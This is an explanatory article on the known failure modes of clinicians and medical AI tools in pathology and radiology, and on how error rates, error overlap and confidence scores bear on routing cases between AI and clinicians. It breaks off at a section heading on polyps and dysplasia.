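# Known Failure Modes of Clinicians and Medical AI, and How They Inform Who Should Handle a Case

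## Two lists of known weaknesses and the choice they inform

A diagnostic error is a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis. Clinicians make such errors, and so does the artificial intelligence (AI) software that now reads X-rays, tissue slides and other clinical data. Both err more often with some patients than with others. A pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) may be reliable on obvious cancers but much less so on a faint patch of inflammation, and a program may do well on common tumours but miss a rare variety of the same disease. A failure mode is a kind of case or circumstance in which a clinician or an AI tool errs more often than usual, described well enough for others to recognise it when it recurs.

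For an AI tool, the term covers only mistakes on in-scope inputs. Developers design and validate each tool for a given type of scan or specimen, of adequate quality, from a given group of patients, and an input that meets those conditions is in scope. If a hospital runs a child's biopsy through a program validated only on adults, a wrong answer reflects misuse, and checking the patient's age would have prevented it. A wrong answer on an adult's biopsy is harder to guard against, because the input meets the program's conditions.

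Anyone who knew the weaknesses of both clinicians and AI could use them to decide who handles which case. Routing means assigning a case to the AI only, to a clinician only, or to a clinician who sees the AI's output. A routing rule is the condition that determines which of these three assignments a case gets. It can use only features observable before anyone decides the case, such as the patient's age or a past transplant. "Slides on which the AI is wrong" wouldn't work as a rule, because nobody knows which slides those are until a pathologist has read them.

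Much of the public argument is about whether doctors should stay involved at all. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quoted John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". That same week, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at providing health care. Routing is the narrower question of which cases should go where, and on what evidence.

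### Measuring error

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the best available answer against which to judge both clinician and AI. It may be a biopsy result, the patient's later course or an expert panel's judgment. A false negative is a diseased case that the reader, whether clinician or AI, misses, and a false positive is a healthy case that the reader flags as diseased. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears.

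Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, reviewed the mistakes of IGUANA, a program that sorts slides of bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal. They used 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients at one English hospital trust and took pathologists' diagnoses as the reference standard. They initially counted 230 false negatives and 116 false positives. The other figures below are rounded and derived from their statement that 42% of the slides were abnormal.

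| | Abnormal according to pathologist | Normal according to pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| IGUANA output: abnormal | about 1,890 | 116 |
| IGUANA output: normal | 230 | about 2,810 |
| All slides | about 2,120 | about 2,930 |

Sensitivity here is 1,890 out of 2,120, or 89%, and specificity is 2,810 out of 2,930, or 96%. A hospital that wanted the program to issue normal reports unaided would use the middle row instead. IGUANA classified roughly 3,040 slides as normal, of which 230, about one in thirteen, were abnormal. That proportion depends on the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, healthy and diseased cases. If only 10% of the slides had been abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given about one wrong normal report in eighty.

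None of these figures measures how much a mistake matters. Evans and Snead (2024) point out in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that a missed cancer and a missed mild inflammation each count as one false negative, though the consequences for the two patients are very different. A false positive from a screening tool mostly wastes a pathologist's time. Evans and colleagues examined 129 patients' cases containing misses by IGUANA and judged that 88% would have caused the patient no harm and that one would have caused major harm. A catalogue of failure modes therefore has to name the disease and its setting, because an error rate alone is not enough to write a rule for routing cases.

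Many AI tools also attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. The score is well calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that outputs scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. But calibration is an average, so it can hide a failure mode. Suppose a program gives 1,000 slides a score of 0.95 and classifies 950 of them correctly, which is perfect calibration. The 50 errors might still include all 20 slides in the batch that show one particular disease, so the program would be wrong about that disease every time, at 95% confidence. The 2026 review *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, which concerns cancers that spread along nerves, also describes how AI errors can recur systematically across similar cases, and how a confident false negative gives the pathologist no reason to look again.

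### Six factors and three pathways

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, proposed that the rules for routing cases account for known failure modes. In current practice, AI tends to serve only as an adviser, and a clinician decides every case. The researchers see little evidence that this arrangement improves overall performance. The AI's output can anchor a clinician to a wrong diagnosis, and the clinician still has to read every case.

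Some earlier schemes let AI handle part of the caseload, mainly based on its confidence score. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one of them, CoDoC, in which a second program uses the score to choose between the AI's reading of an image and a clinician's. Jia and colleagues objected that some decisions are serious enough to need a human, however confident the AI is. They also noted that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that researchers have not agreed on the best way to compute a confidence score.

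Their own "delegation criteria", which are routing rules under another name, draw on six factors. The type of task comes first, because it settles whether the scheme is suitable at all. Reading images and laboratory results suits it better than intensive care, where a patient's condition changes by the hour. The team must then fix the exact input, the possible outputs and the patient group. After that it weighs the other five factors together, with no ranking among them:

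- clinical context, such as medical history, symptoms and other test results
- criticality, meaning how much a given output affects the patient's care
- the AI's confidence score
- failure modes of the AI
- failure modes of humans

The design team asks whether validation studies or other evidence have revealed any AI failure modes that further training cannot easily remove. If so, it should consider directing those cases to humans. Jia and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool that missed several less typical forms of tumour. The team also asks whether clinicians have known failure modes in this setting. If they do, it should consider using the AI to support them. For this, Jia and colleagues cite pathologists' errors with serrated polyps and with dysplasia, a precancerous change.

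Jia and colleagues would take a case away from the AI if it has a known weakness there, but if clinicians have the known weakness, a clinician keeps the case and also sees the AI's output. Evidence that doctors do badly on some kind of case is never enough by itself to send it to the AI alone. This caution is sensible, since a clinician can weigh the patient's history and order more tests. But it only remedies the clinicians' weakness if the AI's advice helps them, which Jia and colleagues doubted at the outset. They hope to improve on ordinary advice by giving the clinician the reasons for a prediction, and perhaps by displaying only confident abnormal findings. The paper proposes this arrangement but does not test it.

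### The COBIx example

Jia and colleagues applied their criteria to COBIx, an AI tool for biopsies of the colon and rectum. The three who contributed that part of the paper all have ties to Histofy Ltd, which the University of Warwick's *COBIx* names as the owner of the algorithm. David Snead is a co-founder, shareholder and director, Simon Graham is a co-founder and shareholder, and Harriet Evans works occasional sessions for the company. They declared these interests in the paper.

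Automation could save pathologists time on normal biopsies. According to the validation protocol, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025), about a third of large bowel biopsies at seven British sites were normal, and a pathologist has to examine those nearly as carefully as the rest.

COBIx works on digital images of slides from adults, coloured with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard tissue stain. A quality check first removes samples that include tissue from outside the colon, samples with too little tissue, and images with blur or folds. All of these go to a pathologist. The program then outlines glands, cell nuclei and other structures, and a neural network uses their features to place the slide in one of five classes.

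One class is normal. The four abnormal classes divide slides into neoplastic (tumours and precancerous growths) and non-neoplastic, each either urgent or non-urgent. Under the protocol, a neoplastic specimen is urgent if it shows invasive cancer or high-grade dysplasia, and a non-neoplastic one is urgent if it shows active inflammation or ulceration. The classes also account for criticality through deliberately strict cut-offs for high-risk features. Even a small area of cancer should put the whole slide in an abnormal class, and a pathologist sees every abnormal slide.

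Next, the team would calibrate the confidence score and choose a threshold by checking how far the error rate falls as less confident predictions are excluded. A slide that scores below the threshold goes to a pathologist, who may ask for the AI's prediction. If the score is above the threshold and the AI classifies the slide as abnormal, the slide goes to a pathologist along with the AI's output. If the AI classifies it as normal, the next step depends on what the endoscopist who took the biopsy saw when viewing the bowel lining through a camera. The AI makes the diagnosis alone if the endoscopy was also normal, but a pathologist reads the slide if the endoscopist saw an abnormality.

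The endoscopy cross-check is valuable because it requires no list of what the AI gets wrong. Any disease the endoscopist sees triggers it. It helps much less with disease the camera cannot show. Microscopic colitis, an inflammation that usually leaves the lining looking normal at endoscopy, accounted for 21 of the 218 missed slides that Evans and colleagues reviewed for IGUANA, and for 5 of the 15 cases in which a miss would have harmed the patient. A rule based on this recorded failure mode could help. It might send the biopsy to a pathologist when the referral is for persistent watery diarrhoea, even after a normal endoscopy. Whether COBIx needs such a rule is uncertain. Jia and colleagues cite the IGUANA study for COBIx's development, but the protocol describes COBIx as a combination of two other techniques, so IGUANA's errors may not carry over.

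### Out of scope, or in scope and wrong

Jia and colleagues use two uncommon conditions to show how a patient's history can change who handles a case. One is graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body. It follows stem cell transplants and occasionally organ transplants, and is too rare for COBIx's training to have covered. Jia and colleagues treat it as beyond the tool's scope, so a biopsy goes to a pathologist if the patient's notes mention a transplant.

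Spirochetosis, in which bacteria colonise the bowel lining, causes very little other change in the tissue. The paper mentions it only as a hypothetical. If COBIx turned out to miss it, the case could go to a pathologist when a clinician suspected spirochetosis. Missing it would be an in-scope failure, because the slide is of the right type and quality, from the right kind of patient, and COBIx's task is to separate normal from abnormal in such slides.

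Both rules send the case to a pathologist, but they need different evidence. The transplant rule follows from a known gap in the training data, so it can be adopted without waiting for errors to accumulate. A spirochetosis rule would need evidence that COBIx misses the condition unusually often. Evans and colleagues found three spirochetosis slides among IGUANA's misses and noted that the program's model of the tissue left the condition out. They did not say how many such slides IGUANA had flagged correctly, so a miss rate can't be calculated. The spirochetosis rule would also have a weaker trigger, because anyone can look up a transplant, but a doctor has to suspect spirochetosis before the rule can redirect the case.

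A tool's scope can also change. Evans and colleagues removed small-bowel biopsies from IGUANA's error list because the program was never meant for them. By contrast, the COBIx protocol lists graft-versus-host disease among the rare conditions hospitals should seek out so that researchers can see how the algorithm handles them. If it handled them well, a condition now outside its scope could be added. Jia and colleagues therefore want the delegation criteria reviewed whenever the AI changes.

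There is still no record of COBIx's own errors. ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), the trial registry entry, listed the validation study as completed in June 2026, with 10,594 enrolled and no results posted. The protocol requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, with at least 90% of normal classifications correct. A tool that only just met the second requirement would be wrong in one of every ten normal classifications. The study includes extra rare cases by design, so the figure in routine work could differ, but the requirement gives some idea of how many errors the endoscopy check may have to catch.

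### Why the human list drops out

Jia and colleagues called human failure modes "less relevant" as criteria for COBIx because the situations in which pathologists struggle are variable and poorly defined, and because COBIx may have trouble with the same cases.

Better records might remove the vagueness. Published work already documents some errors, such as those over polyps and dysplasia, though COBIx's five classes do not distinguish types of serrated polyp and so could not help a pathologist who was unsure of the type. A more serious obstacle is that the AI may find the same cases difficult. If it fails where the pathologist fails, even a perfect description of the pathologist's weaknesses gives no reason to use it. Jia and colleagues gave no figures on this, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with their opening premise that humans and AI often make different errors.

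The IGUANA review lends it some support. Many of the misses involved very small or mild abnormalities, which Evans and colleagues thought pathologists might occasionally find hard too. But a pathologist in doubt can cut deeper into the tissue, order special stains or ask a colleague, and IGUANA cannot. So even if both find a slide difficult at first, they may not make the same final error.

So although the scheme has places for two lists, the example uses one hypothetical entry from the AI's list and none from the clinicians' list. For the clinicians' list to affect routing, someone would have to describe clinicians' failure modes precisely enough to spot such cases before a clinician reads them, and then show that the AI does better on them. Jia and colleagues leave open whether either can be done.

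## When a known weakness should change who decides

Whether a case should go to the AI or to a clinician depends on how badly each is likely to do on it. Let f(x) be the expected loss if a clinician decides case x, and g(x) the expected loss if the AI does. The simplest measure of expected loss is the chance of a wrong answer, though a hospital can count a missed cancer for more than a false alarm. A clinician's reading also takes time away from other patients, and c is the resulting loss to them. The hospital may also give AI errors a greater weight, w, than the same errors by a clinician, perhaps because AI errors are harder to find and correct. At w = 4, one AI error counts as much as four clinician errors.

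The total loss for a caseload is w·g(x) added up over the AI's cases, plus f(x) + c added up over the clinicians' cases. Each case enters only one of these sums, and what it adds doesn't depend on where the other cases go. The total is therefore lowest when every case goes where it adds least, which means sending case x to the AI when

w·g(x) < f(x) + c

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, set up nearly the same problem, but with a fixed amount of clinician effort instead of a price for time. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that if clinicians can read only a certain share of cases, they should get those on which the AI's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most. The excess at the point where capacity runs out corresponds to c.

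The true values of f(x) and g(x) for a new patient depend on the right answer, which isn't known yet, so a hospital has to estimate them from similar earlier cases. A catalogue of failure modes helps by describing groups of cases in which f(x) or g(x) is unusually high.

### An invented caseload

Suppose a breast screening service has 1,000 mammograms to read. Of these, 200 show dense breasts, whose glandular and fibrous tissue can hide a tumour. Another 100 arrive overnight, when clinicians are tired, and the remaining 700 are routine.

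| Group | Cases | Clinician error rate | AI error rate | Clinician errors | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 3% | 1% | 21 | 7 |
| Dense breast | 200 | 10% | 25% | 20 | 50 |
| Overnight | 100 | 20% | 8% | 20 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.1% | 6.5% | 61 | 65 |

Clinicians are slightly better on average, so a hospital that went by averages would keep them on every case and accept 61 errors. If clinicians read only the dense-breast cases and the AI reads the rest, the total falls to 7 + 20 + 8 = 35. The averages also depend on the case mix. With 100 dense-breast cases and 800 routine ones, and no change in either's skill at reading mammograms, clinicians would make 54 errors and the AI 41.

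Routing also frees clinicians from reading 800 of the mammograms, and Raghu and colleagues pointed out that a hospital can use the saved effort on the remaining cases. If a second reading of each dense-breast case cut the error rate there from 10% to 7%, the total would drop to 29 errors. If clinicians were in short supply and could read only 150 mammograms, all 150 should be dense-breast cases, and the AI would have to read the other 50 dense-breast cases. The expected total would then be about 43 errors. Each additional dense-breast case read by a clinician instead of the AI would avert an expected 0.15 errors, the difference between the AI's 25% error rate and the clinicians' 10%.

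This assumes that the service can identify dense breasts. If 40 of the 200 cases go unrecognised and reach the AI, clinicians make 16 errors on the 160 they receive and the AI makes 10 on the 40. The total rises to 41, still far below 61. But 26 of those errors affect women with dense breasts, compared with 20 if clinicians had read all their cases, so the service improves overall while results for this group get worse.

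In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) assumed that in each group a combined system does no better than the better of the human and the algorithm, and no worse than the worse of the two. They proved that, under this assumption, a system that beats both the human's and the algorithm's average cannot also improve on the unaided human in every group. Perfect routing would leave results for women with dense breasts unchanged, and imperfect routing makes them worse.

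If clinicians' time is not counted, a high enough weight on AI errors (w) can undo the whole scheme by returning both the routine and overnight groups to clinicians. At w = 4, the AI's 7 errors on routine cases count as 28, against the clinicians' 21, and its errors on overnight cases count as 32, against 20. As the weight rises, the overnight group returns first, at 2.5 compared with 3 for routine cases, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the two error rates, not the gap between them. Counting clinicians' time would send routine cases back to the AI even at w = 4, provided that 100 readings count for more than one clinician error. Two hospitals that agree on every error rate in the table could therefore route the same patient differently if they weight AI errors or clinicians' time differently.

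### What a catalogue entry has to establish

For an entry in the catalogue to justify a routing rule, four conditions must hold:

1. Error rates in the group differ from those elsewhere.
2. The other decision-maker does better on that group.
3. Staff or software can recognise the group before anyone decides the case.
4. Switching changes an action that matters.

Donahue and colleagues support the requirements on error rates with a formal model. In it, no combination of two parties can beat the better one if both have the same error rate in every group, or if one is at least as good as the other everywhere. A known weakness is therefore not enough reason to change who decides. For example, an AI tool might be wrong on 5% of ordinary scans and 15% of scans with metal implants. That weakness belongs in the catalogue, but if clinicians are wrong on 20% of the implant scans, those scans should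 stay with the AI.

A doctor and an algorithm can also complement each other when they share a weakness. Donahue and colleagues built an example in which both grade the severity of a disease and both do worse on the same half of the patients. On that half, the doctor is off by 1.48 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.53. On the other half, the doctor is off by only 0.02 and the algorithm by 0.47. A combination that gives three-quarters of the weight to the better party in each half is off by 0.45 overall, compared with 0.75 for the doctor and 0.50 for the algorithm alone. So even if COBIx struggles with the same slides as pathologists, as Jia and colleagues thought it might, those slides can still be worth routing if one party makes far fewer mistakes on them.

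Many plausible entries fail because no one can recognise the relevant cases in advance. Suppose a review finds that an AI tool often misses small cancers that are low-grade, meaning their cells still look fairly normal under a microscope. Someone has to find the tumour to know its size, and a pathologist has to examine a sample to grade it. By then, the AI has already missed the tumour or a clinician has already read the image.

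Another difficulty is that such an entry describes only women who have cancer, whereas a routing rule applies to everyone who shares some visible feature, most of whom are healthy. The service would have to use a substitute such as breast density and measure both parties' error rates again among all women with dense breasts. An AI tool that misses more cancers in that group might still give fewer false alarms, and f and g have to account for both kinds of error.

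The AI's own score is one feature available before a clinician looks at a case. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* compared radiologists with two AI tools cleared by the US regulator, and found that radiologists were least accurate on the cases the AI most confidently rated as low-risk, many of which they flagged as suspicious. A hospital could identify these cases by their score and let the AI handle them. But hardly any of these patients have the disease, so almost every possible mistake is a false alarm, and the benefit would be fewer unnecessary recalls rather than more cancers found.

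A hospital might instead train a second program to recognise the kind of case on which the AI has gone wrong before. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested whether this approach still works when conditions change. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen "exceptional" case above an ordinary one fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.61 or 0.62 on new data in three separate tests. Guessing would score 0.5. The data were film ratings, so the size of the drop may be a poor guide to medicine. But medical cases also change as scanners and patients change, and a clinician has no stable description to check if the group is defined only as "cases like past errors".

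### Knowledge that changes no action

Even a clinician who knows something the AI has missed may add nothing to a patient's care. If the AI's estimate already justifies a biopsy and the clinician's opinion only raises the estimated probability of cancer, the patient has a biopsy either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, gave a measure of an opinion's value that accounts for whether it would change the decision.

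They start from the AI's estimate of the probability of disease and the action that is best under it. A clinician then gives an opinion, and the estimate moves. Boundary regret is the loss from keeping the original action after this move. It is zero if the original action is still the best one. Shah and colleagues proved that

value of consulting the clinician = expected boundary regret

where the expectation runs over all the opinions the clinician might give. The proof is short. Weighted by how likely they are, the possible new estimates average out to the old one, so a hospital that always kept its original action would gain nothing on average from asking. Any gain has to come from the cases in which the opinion carries the estimate across an action threshold.

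Take an AI estimate of 30% and a hospital that treats above 50%, with all errors counting equally:

- One clinician's opinion would move the estimate to 20% or 40%, with equal chance. The hospital never treats, so the opinion is worth 0.
- Another's would move it to 10% (with probability 0.6) or 60% (with probability 0.4). At 60%, treating is right 60% of the time and not treating 40%, so the opinion is worth 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08.

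The second opinion yields eight more correct decisions per 100 such patients. If treating a sick patient correctly counts twice as much as leaving a healthy one alone, the threshold for treatment drops to one third. The first clinician's opinion then becomes worth having, even though the clinician knows no more than before, because it can raise the estimate from 30% to 40% and change the decision.

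Shah and colleagues looked for the same effect in 500 chest X-rays, using an existing AI classifier and five radiologists' readings for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For each of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, they checked whether the cases in which the radiologist most improved the prediction also had the most boundary regret. They repeated the analysis under three reward schemes. The last column of the table covers the 10% of cases on which the radiologist disagreed most strongly with the AI.

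| Reward scheme | Action threshold | Correlation of better prediction with boundary regret | Strong disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors count equally | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| A missed disease counts five times | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| A false alarm counts five times | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

When misses and false alarms counted equally, the radiologists' extra knowledge was mostly useful. When false alarms counted five times as much as misses, the threshold was far above most of the AI's estimates, so even a sharp disagreement rarely changed what the hospital should do. In 18 of the 25 pairings, no case had any boundary regret, so the last correlation is based on only the other seven.

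The researchers then asked which cases a radiologist should review if there is time for only a few. When missed disease and false alarms were weighted equally and 10% of cases were reviewed, choosing cases by expected boundary regret gave 8.8 extra correct decisions per 100 cases, compared with 7.4 for choosing those closest to the threshold and 3.9 for choosing at random. However, the method needs the right weights for each type of error. The cases chosen under equal weights and those chosen under a fivefold penalty on missed disease did not overlap at all when up to 20% of cases were reviewed. A hospital therefore can't determine which cases its clinicians should see until it has decided how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

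The figures should be read with caution. The reference standard was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, so a mistake that radiologists commonly make would have counted as correct. Also, although the identity is exact, a hospital can only apply it using probability estimates, and these need to be good. In simulations, when the researchers distorted the odds of one estimate by a factor of about 2.7, some of the distortions produced a positive score in a quarter to a half of the cases where the true value was zero.

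### When both are wrong about the same patient

The inequality at the start compares a clinician alone with the AI alone. A third option is a clinician who sees the AI's output, and that error rate can't be calculated from the other two. It depends partly on error overlap, which is how often both are wrong on the same case compared with how often that would happen by chance. If two readers are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors coincide completely, both are wrong on 10%, and the second reader catches none of the first reader's errors.

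Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, proposed that hospitals measure this before they adopt a language model, by recording the clinician's unaided answer and the model's answer to the same case. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the AI on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases. Both are wrong on 15, which is 2.1 times as many.

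Errors usually overlap more than chance predicts, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. In the screening example, suppose the clinicians' errors and the AI's are independent within each of the three groups. Both would then be wrong on about 7 of the 1,000 mammograms, mostly dense-breast cases. If their errors were independent across all the mammograms, the overall error rates of 6.1% and 6.5% would predict only 4. A hospital that looked only at the totals might conclude that the clinicians and the AI share a blind spot, when the extra overlap comes from a group of patients who are difficult for both. Amoei and colleagues therefore want overlap reported separately for different kinds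 of case.

Overlap between the clinicians' and the AI's errors also limits how much the hospital can improve on routing by group, which cut the errors in the screening example to 35. If the errors are independent within each group, someone who always picked the right answer when the two readers differed would make only about 7 errors. If the errors overlap as much as the error rates allow, that person would still make 35, and showing clinicians the AI's output could at best match routing by group.

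Clinicians don't always pick the right answer when the AI disagrees with them. In the table above, the AI could correct clinicians' errors in 80 cases and mislead them in 60 they would have got right. If clinicians follow the AI in half of each group, their errors fall from 95 to 95 − 40 + 30 = 85. If they follow it in half of the first group and three-quarters of the second, which could happen if the AI's mistakes look convincing, their errors rise to 100. When clinicians and the AI make few of the same errors, the AI can correct more of the clinicians' errors, but more of its own errors fall on cases the clinicians would have got right.

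The clinician and the AI may also stop being independent once they work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The AI can also sway the clinician. Qazi and colleagues measured this effect, called automation bias, in a randomised trial of physicians who received wrong advice. Automation bias may also grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that radiologists at one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the blood clots in the lung that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone can't show whether they had learned when the tool was reliable or had stopped checking it as closely.

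To protect independence, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record a judgment before they see the AI's, and a second clinician who has seen neither answer to review any disagreement. In their example, this would add 140 readings per 1,000 cases. They also suggest auditing each tool and rejecting it if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance level. By their calculation, however, a clinician and tool whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many cases against a reference standard, so the rule would exclude many tools that deserved to pass.

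Others would drop the third option where the AI is strong. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argued that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct it is likely to make the results worse. That follows if the AI is better on every case. If it is better only on average, or in every group anyone has measured, the clinician may still be right about some patients where the AI is wrong. Whether the clinician should be able to correct the AI then depends on whether they can tell which patients those are.

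### Why confidence alone cannot settle it

Following whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than following either party alone, even when both parties' confidence is perfectly calibrated. This follows from a theorem that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They considered yes-or-no questions in which each party states a probability and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. They called a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the caseload. They proved that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

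A small caseload of 82 patients, built by the method in their proof, shows how the more confident party can lead a hospital astray:

| Patients | Truth | AI's probability of disease | Clinician's probability of disease | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | healthy | 0.9 | 0.2 | diseased (wrong) |
| 36 | diseased | 0.9 | 1.0 | diseased |
| 1 | diseased | 1.0 | 0.2 | diseased |
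| 4 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.9 | diseased (wrong) |
| 36 | diseased | 1.0 | 0.9 | diseased |
| 1 | diseased | 0.2 | 1.0 | diseased |

The AI and the clinician are both calibrated. Each gives 40 patients a 0.9 probability of disease, and 36 of them are diseased. Each gives another five patients 0.2, and one of them is diseased. Either alone would make 5 errors, but following whichever is more confident about each patient produces 8. The AI's 0.9 is accurate across all 40 patients, but not for the four to whom the clinician gives 0.2, none of whom is diseased.

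Averaging the two probabilities fails in the same general way for some caseloads, as does letting the AI decide whenever its confidence passes a threshold and leaving the rest to a clinician. The exception for complete certainty allows one party to decide every case while the other overrules only obvious mistakes. This requires a justified confidence of 1, so 0.95 isn't enough.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that such rules usually fail. It covers only yes-or-no answers in which all errors count equally, and rules that use only the two probabilities. It doesn't cover routing by breast density, because density is additional information about the patient. Peng and colleagues identified two things that make successful combinations possible: independent errors, and data on how both parties perform on the same cases. Nobody can guarantee that a clinician and an AI tool make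 independent errors. But with data on both parties' performance for the 82 patients, a hospital could see that everyone who received 0.9 from one party and 0.2 from the other was healthy. It could then classify those eight patients correctly and make no errors at all.

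## Reviews of records and second readings: how clinicians err

Hospitals rarely keep track of their clinicians' mistakes, because nobody checks most diagnoses against a more reliable answer. Researchers have to look for the errors afterwards, and every method they use misses some.

| Method | Errors it catches | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading by someone who hasn't seen the first result | Disagreements on ordinary cases, including harmless ones | Mistakes that both readers make |
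| Review of earlier images after a late diagnosis | Disease that was visible but unreported | False alarms, and disease that never came to light |
| Autopsy | Disease nobody suspected in life | Errors in patients who survived or had no autopsy |
| Malpractice claims | Errors followed by serious injury | Harmless errors, and injuries to patients who don't sue |
| Incident reports | Errors that staff notice, often with details of working conditions | Errors that nobody notices or cares to report |
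| Comparison of clinicians with similar patients | Differences in skill or habit | Mistakes that all of them make |

Reviews of earlier images are especially prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study in which radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. Radiologists who didn't know the outcome saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, and those who knew saw them in 75%. A catalogue built from the second figure would list nearly twice as many misses as one built from the first. The same caution applies when researchers use AI to re-read interval cancers, which are found between a negative screening and the next one due.

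Autopsies avoid that problem but cover an unusual group. At the Mayo Clinic, 16 of 100 patients autopsied after dying in intensive care had a major undiagnosed condition whose treatment might have prolonged their lives. Claims files are skewed towards severe injury, and Brady notes that verdicts often depend on the degree of disability rather than on whether the doctor was negligent. Brady also distinguishes errors, where the radiologist should have reached a known correct answer, from discrepancies, where competent radiologists can reasonably differ. Disagreement between two readings isn't enough to show which of these occurred.

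Even an accurately measured error rate depends on the case mix. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% on films that show an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice. These figures are compatible because, if 12% of films were abnormal, radiologists who missed a third of those and made no other errors would have an overall error rate of 4%.

### What the classifications describe

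The most widely used classification of radiologists' errors comes from Kim and Mansfield's *Fool me twice* (2014). According to *Errors in Radiology*, two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, collected between 2002 and 2010, and sorted the 1,269 errors they found into twelve types.

| Type | What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | Radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42% |
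| Satisfaction of search | Radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | Radiologist saw the abnormality but gave the wrong cause | 9% |
| Location | Abnormality lay outside the area of interest | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | Radiologist relied on an earlier, mistaken report | 6% |
| Prior examination | Radiologist did not consult earlier images | 5% |
| Lack of knowledge | Radiologist did not know what the finding meant | 3% |
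| Technique | The examination itself was inadequate | 2% |
| History | Clinical history was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Complacency | Radiologist read too much into a finding | 1% |
| Poor communication | Correct report did not reach the referring doctor | under 1% |
| Complication | A procedure went wrong | under 1% |

Most of these errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist doesn't notice the abnormality. In an interpretive error, the radiologist notices it but misjudges it. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of all radiology errors. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives under-reading alone as 82%, apparently by counting examinations instead of errors. Under-reading made up 42% of the 1,269 errors, or about 533, which is 81% of the 656 examinations.

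The tiny share for over-reading is weak evidence of how often radiologists raise false alarms, because Kim and Mansfield collected delayed diagnoses, and a false alarm in a healthy patient isn't one. Their cases also came from conferences held to discuss problems, so they may not represent the hospital's errors in general. But the cases do show that a miss can persist. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reported that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on later examinations in 196 of the 656 cases.

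Other schemes classify errors by the stage at which they occur. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* regroups Kim and Mansfield's types into errors in collecting data, analysing it and communicating the result. Outside imaging, the process starts earlier, with the patient's account and the choice of tests. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 errors at five American teaching hospitals and divided their causes into three kinds. Cognitive causes, such as settling on a diagnosis too soon, contributed to 74 errors. System causes, such as poor coordination or a lost test result, contributed to 65. Only seven errors were purely "no-fault", for instance because the disease presented misleadingly. Most errors had several causes, so it would be inaccurate to blame each error on the doctor alone or the hospital alone.

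A larger review of hospital patients found problems at similar stages. In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (2024), Auerbach and colleagues had pairs of clinicians examine 2,428 records from 29 American academic hospitals. The clinicians found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of patients and judged that errors had contributed to harm or death in 18%. Problems with assessing the patient and with ordering or interpreting tests stood out. The 23% doesn't apply to hospital patients in general, because these patients had deteriorated badly. The reviewers knew this, so hindsight may have raised the figure.

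Such classifications help a hospital decide what to fix. But most of their categories, such as under-reading, describe what the radiologist did, so they do not give the hospital a recognisable group of patients to route.

### Polyps and dysplasia

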